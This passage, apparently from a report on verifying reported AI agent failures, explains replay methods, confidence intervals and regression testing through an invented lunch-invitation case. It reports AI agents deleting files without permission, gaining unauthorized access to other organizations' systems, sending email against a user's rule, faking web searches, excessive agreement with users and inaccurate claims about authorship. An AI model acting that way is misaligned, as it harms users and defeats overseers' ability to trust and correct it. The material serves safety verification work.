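| Repeated recorded-prefix replay | Messages, tool results and whatever else the verifier can rebuild | A safe copy of the environment for every run | The agent fails at this rate from this state |
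| Cut-point replay | Recorded results at chosen steps | Marking the steps in the code before anything goes wrong | A repair stops this failure |
| Replay with one change to the history | Everything except the change | Two sets of runs, plus a test of the restored state | The changed item contributed to the failure |

### Sampling the last turn many times

Repeated full-history replay needs no special software. If k of n replays show the failure, the verifier should publish the reproduction rate, k/n, with an interval. The Wilson interval works well for small samples and for rates near zero. Its 95% limits are

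(k + 1.92 ± 1.96 √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)) / (n + 3.84)

If the failure recurs in 7 of 10 replays, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its recurrence rate runs from 40% to 89%. If it recurs in 70 of 100, the interval narrows to between 60% and 78%. Ten replays without a failure give an upper limit of 28%, so they don't rule out a failure that occurs one time in four.

AI companies already replay real conversations in this way, mostly to test new models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes OpenAI's method. The team takes ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cuts each one after a randomly chosen user message and has an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader then checks for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The team analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and its forecasts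 of misbehavior rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

In a control that matters more for verification, the team had GPT-5.4 write new replies to conversations from its own deployment, then compared the failure rates with those in the live product. With the same model and real histories, the remaining differences came mainly from the software around the model. These differences accounted for most of the largest forecast errors. The worst error was for GPT-5.4 using its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The team predicted that this would happen in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Even a company with genuine logs and the right model can therefore get a reproduction rate badly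 wrong if its replay software differs from its product.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test that comes closer to checking incident reports. Researchers collected internal coding sessions in which Mythos Preview or Claude Opus 4.6 had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. They cut each transcript just before the destructive action and sampled one new action from each model. Both models acted destructively less than half the time, so a single replay would usually have missed these failures.

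Sampling one action may also understate the rate, because an agent can inspect a folder and delete it on the next step. How much the two models differed depended heavily on which of them had written the transcript.

Anthropic has also tested whether newer models recover when they take over a conversation that an older model handled badly. The test used conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had shared through the feedback button. The table compares the share of appropriate responses in this test with the shares in two tests that used written scenarios.

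| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Multi-turn scenarios | Continuing real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The three models score almost the same on single messages but very differently on real conversations. The tests used different situations, so the gaps don't measure the effect of history. Anthropic also cautions that the last column does not show how a newer model would behave from the start of a chat. A good score there means that the newer model can get out of the situation, but it is little evidence of whether the model would have got into it.

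Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) applies the same method to excessive agreement with users. The team chose conversations in which earlier models had been too agreeable and found that two newer models were less so. A verifier who copies this design should also replay the old model, because it will usually do better on a second attempt, as GPT-4o did in DelusionEval.

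### Who wrote the earlier replies

Replaying a transcript on a different model can also lower the reproduction rate, because the new model may react to replies it did not write. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* with harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They kept questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings, inserted text in which the model took the opposite view, and let it continue.

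When the team asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether someone had inserted the text, it recognized 9 to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never said its own text had been inserted. It often returned to its usual preference without recognizing the insertion, as it did in 28% of trials where the insertion was a complete earlier reply. A verifier who wants to know how often a failure recurs should therefore use the model that wrote the original replies.

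The labels that show who wrote each message can also affect whether a failure reproduces. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or stored memory. Models then openly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. A verifier who pastes a whole transcript into one user message makes a similar change, so the failure may disappear even though every word is there.

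### Turning an incident into a regression test

In September 2026, Chawla and Koul introduced *cut-point replay* with Chronicle as a method for building a regression test from an agent's failure. A regression test checks that a fault has not come back after a later change to the software.

A developer first marks each of the agent's boundaries, the points where it calls the model, calls a tool or chooses what to do next, with one line of code. While the agent runs, Chronicle saves each boundary's inputs and outputs, along with the model version and settings. It removes secrets before saving, and it numbers repeated calls so that the agent's first and second model calls have separate records.

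After an incident, an engineer chooses which calls to run again. In the tests on the six incidents, Chronicle supplied the first model reply from the record, then ran the tool and the second model call live. The engineer also writes a check on the agent's actions, such as whether the tool refused an unsafe request. The recording and the check are then added to the project's code, and the test runs after every later change. If new code makes a recorded step happen more or fewer times than before, the replay stops with an error, but it does not detect a change in the order of the steps.

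The six incidents included a refund that used an order number as the amount, an email sent to too many people and a deleted production file. In all six, the test failed on the faulty tool and passed on the repaired tool, both before and after a harmless edit. Twenty complete replays from the record produced no differences. Recording added about 23 microseconds per call, which is too little delay to be a reason to avoid it.

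Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools to see which the tests would catch. The tests caught 51. Another 110 could not be caught with these recordings because they did not affect how the tool handled the recorded input. The other 31 altered details that the tests did not check, such as a status label. No missed change let the recorded unsafe action through. A test built from one incident therefore protects well against a repeat of that incident, but it may miss a similar one with slightly different numbers.

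Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and checks together and used a simulated model, so their results show only that the mechanism works on small examples. Cut-point replay also works better for faulty tools than for faulty decisions. In the lunch case, it could show that a new lock on the email tool blocks unapproved messages, but not why the model tried to send one.

### Finding the cause by changing the history

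Reading a transcript is a poor way to find out which part of it caused a failure. Shah notes that on one benchmark the best automated judges identified the decisive step only about 14% of the time. Counting causes across many transcripts can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 84.9% of unsafe actions in a collection of attacks on agents followed harmful content from an outside service. But 84.6% of the classified tasks delivered the attack that way, so the finding is not strong evidence against such services.

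Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore propose a standard for claims that an agent failed because of something in its history. The researcher restores the agent and its environment to a point before the failure, prepares two histories that differ only in the suspected cause, and lets the same agent continue from each. They describe four kinds of change:

- correcting earlier mistakes
- attributing the same text to a different source
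- replacing the history with neutral text of the same length
- inserting an error, an outdated value or a compaction summary

The comparison can mislead if the original mistake also changed the environment. If an agent deleted a file, correcting the history to say that the file is safe gives the agent a false account of its environment. The researcher then has to restore the run to a point before the deletion.

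Under the standard, the researcher also publishes a *replay certificate*, the measured rate at which restored runs with an unedited history agree with a separately executed run. The snapshot experiment shows why it is not enough for restored copies to agree with each other. Some claims require the two runs to match step by step, while others require only similar failure rates, within a margin fixed beforehand. The second may be the only option for models on a company's servers.

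A certificate of that second kind requires a lot of data. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sketched, but have not run, an experiment with 288 restored states and three runs of each version. They calculated that it could detect differences of about 8 to 10 percentage points. Showing that two rates agree within 5 points could take the equivalent of about 1,500 independent pairs. A company checking one report will rarely have that much data, so its certificate will be rough.

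In Causal Agent Replay (June 2026), Shah instead asks at what step the failure became hard to avoid. Shah's software can resample a step from the same model, force a different action, replace the result of a tool call, edit the context, or change the model from that step on.

Resampling an early step also reruns every later step. In the lunch case, repeating the restaurant search might prevent the email even though the search had nothing to do with it. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which resampling still clearly changes the outcome, after which the failure was practically settled.

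Some failures happen only when two steps both go wrong. In one of Shah's tests of such a failure, each bad step had a 30% chance of recurring when redrawn. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so it prevents the failure 91% of the time (1 − 0.3²). Redrawing only the second prevents it 70% of the time. These effects add up to 161% because part of the credit is counted twice. Shah divides the credit with Shapley values, which average each step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be held fixed. The correct value is 0.455 for each step, and Shah's tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45.

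This is a good sign that the arithmetic works, but Shah validated the method only on two artificial models with known causes, and it does not cover real tools with side effects. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that Causal Agent Replay describes a measure of how faithfully it replays actions but gives no figure for it. Nobody has validated either approach on failures reported by the public. Both also require many runs for a single report, since resampling each of 30 steps 50 times takes 1,500 runs.

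### Checking the lunch invitation

For the invented lunch case, in which the assistant emailed twelve colleagues without permission, a useful report would include

- the complete transcript in order, with the assistant's replies and the author of each message
- the product, the model name it displayed, and the date and time of the failure
- the session identifier
- the draft invitation and any calendar or restaurant results that the user can see
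- her memory settings, saved memories, standing instructions and connected apps
- a copy of the email from her sent folder and one from a colleague who received it
- the rule she gave in turn 2 and any attempts she made to repeat the failure, including unsuccessful ones.

The two copies of the email are useful because they come from outside the assistant. They prove that the invitation was sent, though the user could have sent it herself.

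The company would first check its log, which is the quickest way to find out whether the conversation took place. It would then run sets of 50 replays, using a stand-in for the email tool. The results below are invented, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Check, in order | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the session | The log matches the transcript and shows the assistant calling the email tool | The failure happened |
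| Final-prompt replay | 0 of 50 send the email (0–7%) | The last message is probably not enough by itself |
| Full-history replay | 3 of 50 (2–16%) | The assistant rarely breaks the rule when it can see it |
| Recorded-prefix replay, with the summary from turn 20 and the saved draft | 31 of 50 (48–74%) | The assistant often fails from the state it was really in |
| The same state, with the rule added to the summary | 2 of 50 (1–13%) | The missing rule caused most of these failures |
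| Restart just before turn 20 | 10 of 50 new summaries omit the rule (11–33%) | The summary often loses the rule |

A verifier who stopped after the full-history replay would probably close this report under the 5-of-10 rule, although the log proves the failure occurred. The last three rows also give a rough estimate of how often similar conversations would go wrong. If 20% of summaries omit the rule, and the assistant sends the email 62% of the time when the rule is missing and 4% of the time when it is present, the overall rate is 0.20 × 0.62 + 0.80 × 0.04, or about 16%.

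Before relying on the comparison, the company should test the restored state. For a simple certificate, it could repeat the recorded actions from turns 21 to 29 in the rebuilt environment and report how many tool results match the log. If the calendar returns different appointments, the difference between 31 and 2 still shows that the rule matters, but 62% may not be the rate the user faced.

The company could then choose from five verdicts instead of simply accepting or rejecting the report.

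| Company log | Replays | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms the failure | The failure recurs | Occurred and reproduced |
| Confirms the failure | It does not recur | Occurred but not reproduced |
| Unavailable | The failure recurs | Reproduced, but occurrence not confirmed |
| Unavailable | It does not recur | Unresolved |
| Contradicts the report | Either result | Did not occur as reported |

The most important verdict to add to single-turn rules is "occurred but not reproduced". With it, a real incident stays in the count, and engineers know they may have no good test for a repair. The company should also publish what state the replays restored and how many it ran, since no failures in 10 runs means much less than none in 500. A report marked "reproduced, but occurrence not confirmed" should go to the engineers but not into the incident count. An unresolved report should stay on file,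 because later reports of the same failure may make it more credible.

### Forged transcripts and incomplete logs

A company's log is the best check against a forged transcript, and a session identifier like the one in FLARE-AI's form makes the log easier to find. Asking the model whether it wrote a reply is much less reliable. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly all the coding transcripts they showed it, including most of its own successful ones. Some models, notably GPT-5.2 and Gemini, were more likely to claim successful work than failed work, which makes their answers less useful for verifying failures. Hidden formatting added by the testing software also changed the answers.

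A search of transcripts can miss a failure that happened. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. It had found them by using an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts. In August, while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, Anthropic discovered that the search had missed a set of relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Searching for one known session is easier, but if no record is found, the case should still be classed as "unresolved" unless the company can show that its logs are complete.

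There is no good way to rule out forgery when someone runs an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) on their own computer. They control the only log, and nobody else may be able to tell whether the original run took place.

The company also has an interest in the verdict. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, warn that a vendor may reject a valid report on statistical grounds that outsiders cannot check. They propose an independent panel to settle disputes, much as the nonprofit MITRE hears appeals over the catalog of software vulnerabilities. Without access to the logs and replay results, a panel could judge only whether the company's explanation sounds reasonable.

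### Private data and hidden state

A complete trajectory can contain medical details, passwords or other people's messages. OpenAI's tests used only conversations from people who allowed their data to improve its models, and Williams and colleagues published only totals. Anthropic gets similar permission for its tests through the feedback button. But the lunch organizer can't really consent for the twelve colleagues whose calendars appear in her log.

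Removing names and numbers reduces the risk, but it can remove whatever triggered the failure. The company can replay the original and edited versions internally and publish the difference in reproduction rates. An outside verifier who receives only the edited version can't make that comparison. When the failure depends on the private details, there may be no version that is safe to share and still reproduces it.

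Outsiders also lack state that only the company holds. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried to replace OpenAI's private conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Models wrote new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. On average, the resulting estimates were within a factor of about three of the real failure rates, which is useful for ordinary chats. For the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two-thirds of the conversations had no more than two user messages, so they had little of the history that long agent runs build up.

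Companies can fill some gaps with simulated tools. Williams and colleagues had a language model invent the tool results for runs of OpenAI's coding agent, then asked a second model to tell the simulated runs from real ones. At first the second model was wrong 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about chance, when the simulator was given the original run, the matching code files, a collection of past tool results and read-only access to network services. This is encouraging, but a realistic result may not be the one that caused the reported failure. Outsiders would also lack most of the materials that made the simulations convincing.

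### Withdrawn models and the cost of checking

Cattell and colleagues note that users usually can't see which version of a model they used. When a company updates or withdraws a model, it could keep the old model, system prompt and product settings until it has settled the reports about them. If it has deleted them, nobody can measure the original failure rate. The log can still support a verdict of "occurred but not reproduced", and a test on the replacement model should get a separate verdict because the system is different.

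The lunch case took 250 runs, and the staff time needed to rebuild files and accounts could easily cost more than the runs. A company that receives thousands of reports, many of them written by AI, can't do this for all of them. It can begin with an automatic log lookup and ten replays. Ten replays will almost certainly show a failure that recurs 62% of the time, but they will miss one that recurs 6% of the time more than half the time. The company could then reserve longer tests for reports of severe harm. It should fix the number of runs in advance, because stopping as soon as the failure appears makes it look more common than it is.

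Screening of this kind will still miss some rare failures with mild consequences, and probably many that take hours of agent work to reproduce. Before giving its staff wider access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested the model for 24 hours, partly by replaying a week of real coding prompts. The most concerning behavior appeared only later, in monitored use. Anthropic blamed this on the short deadline, the limited range of situations and the difficulty of imitating very long sessions.
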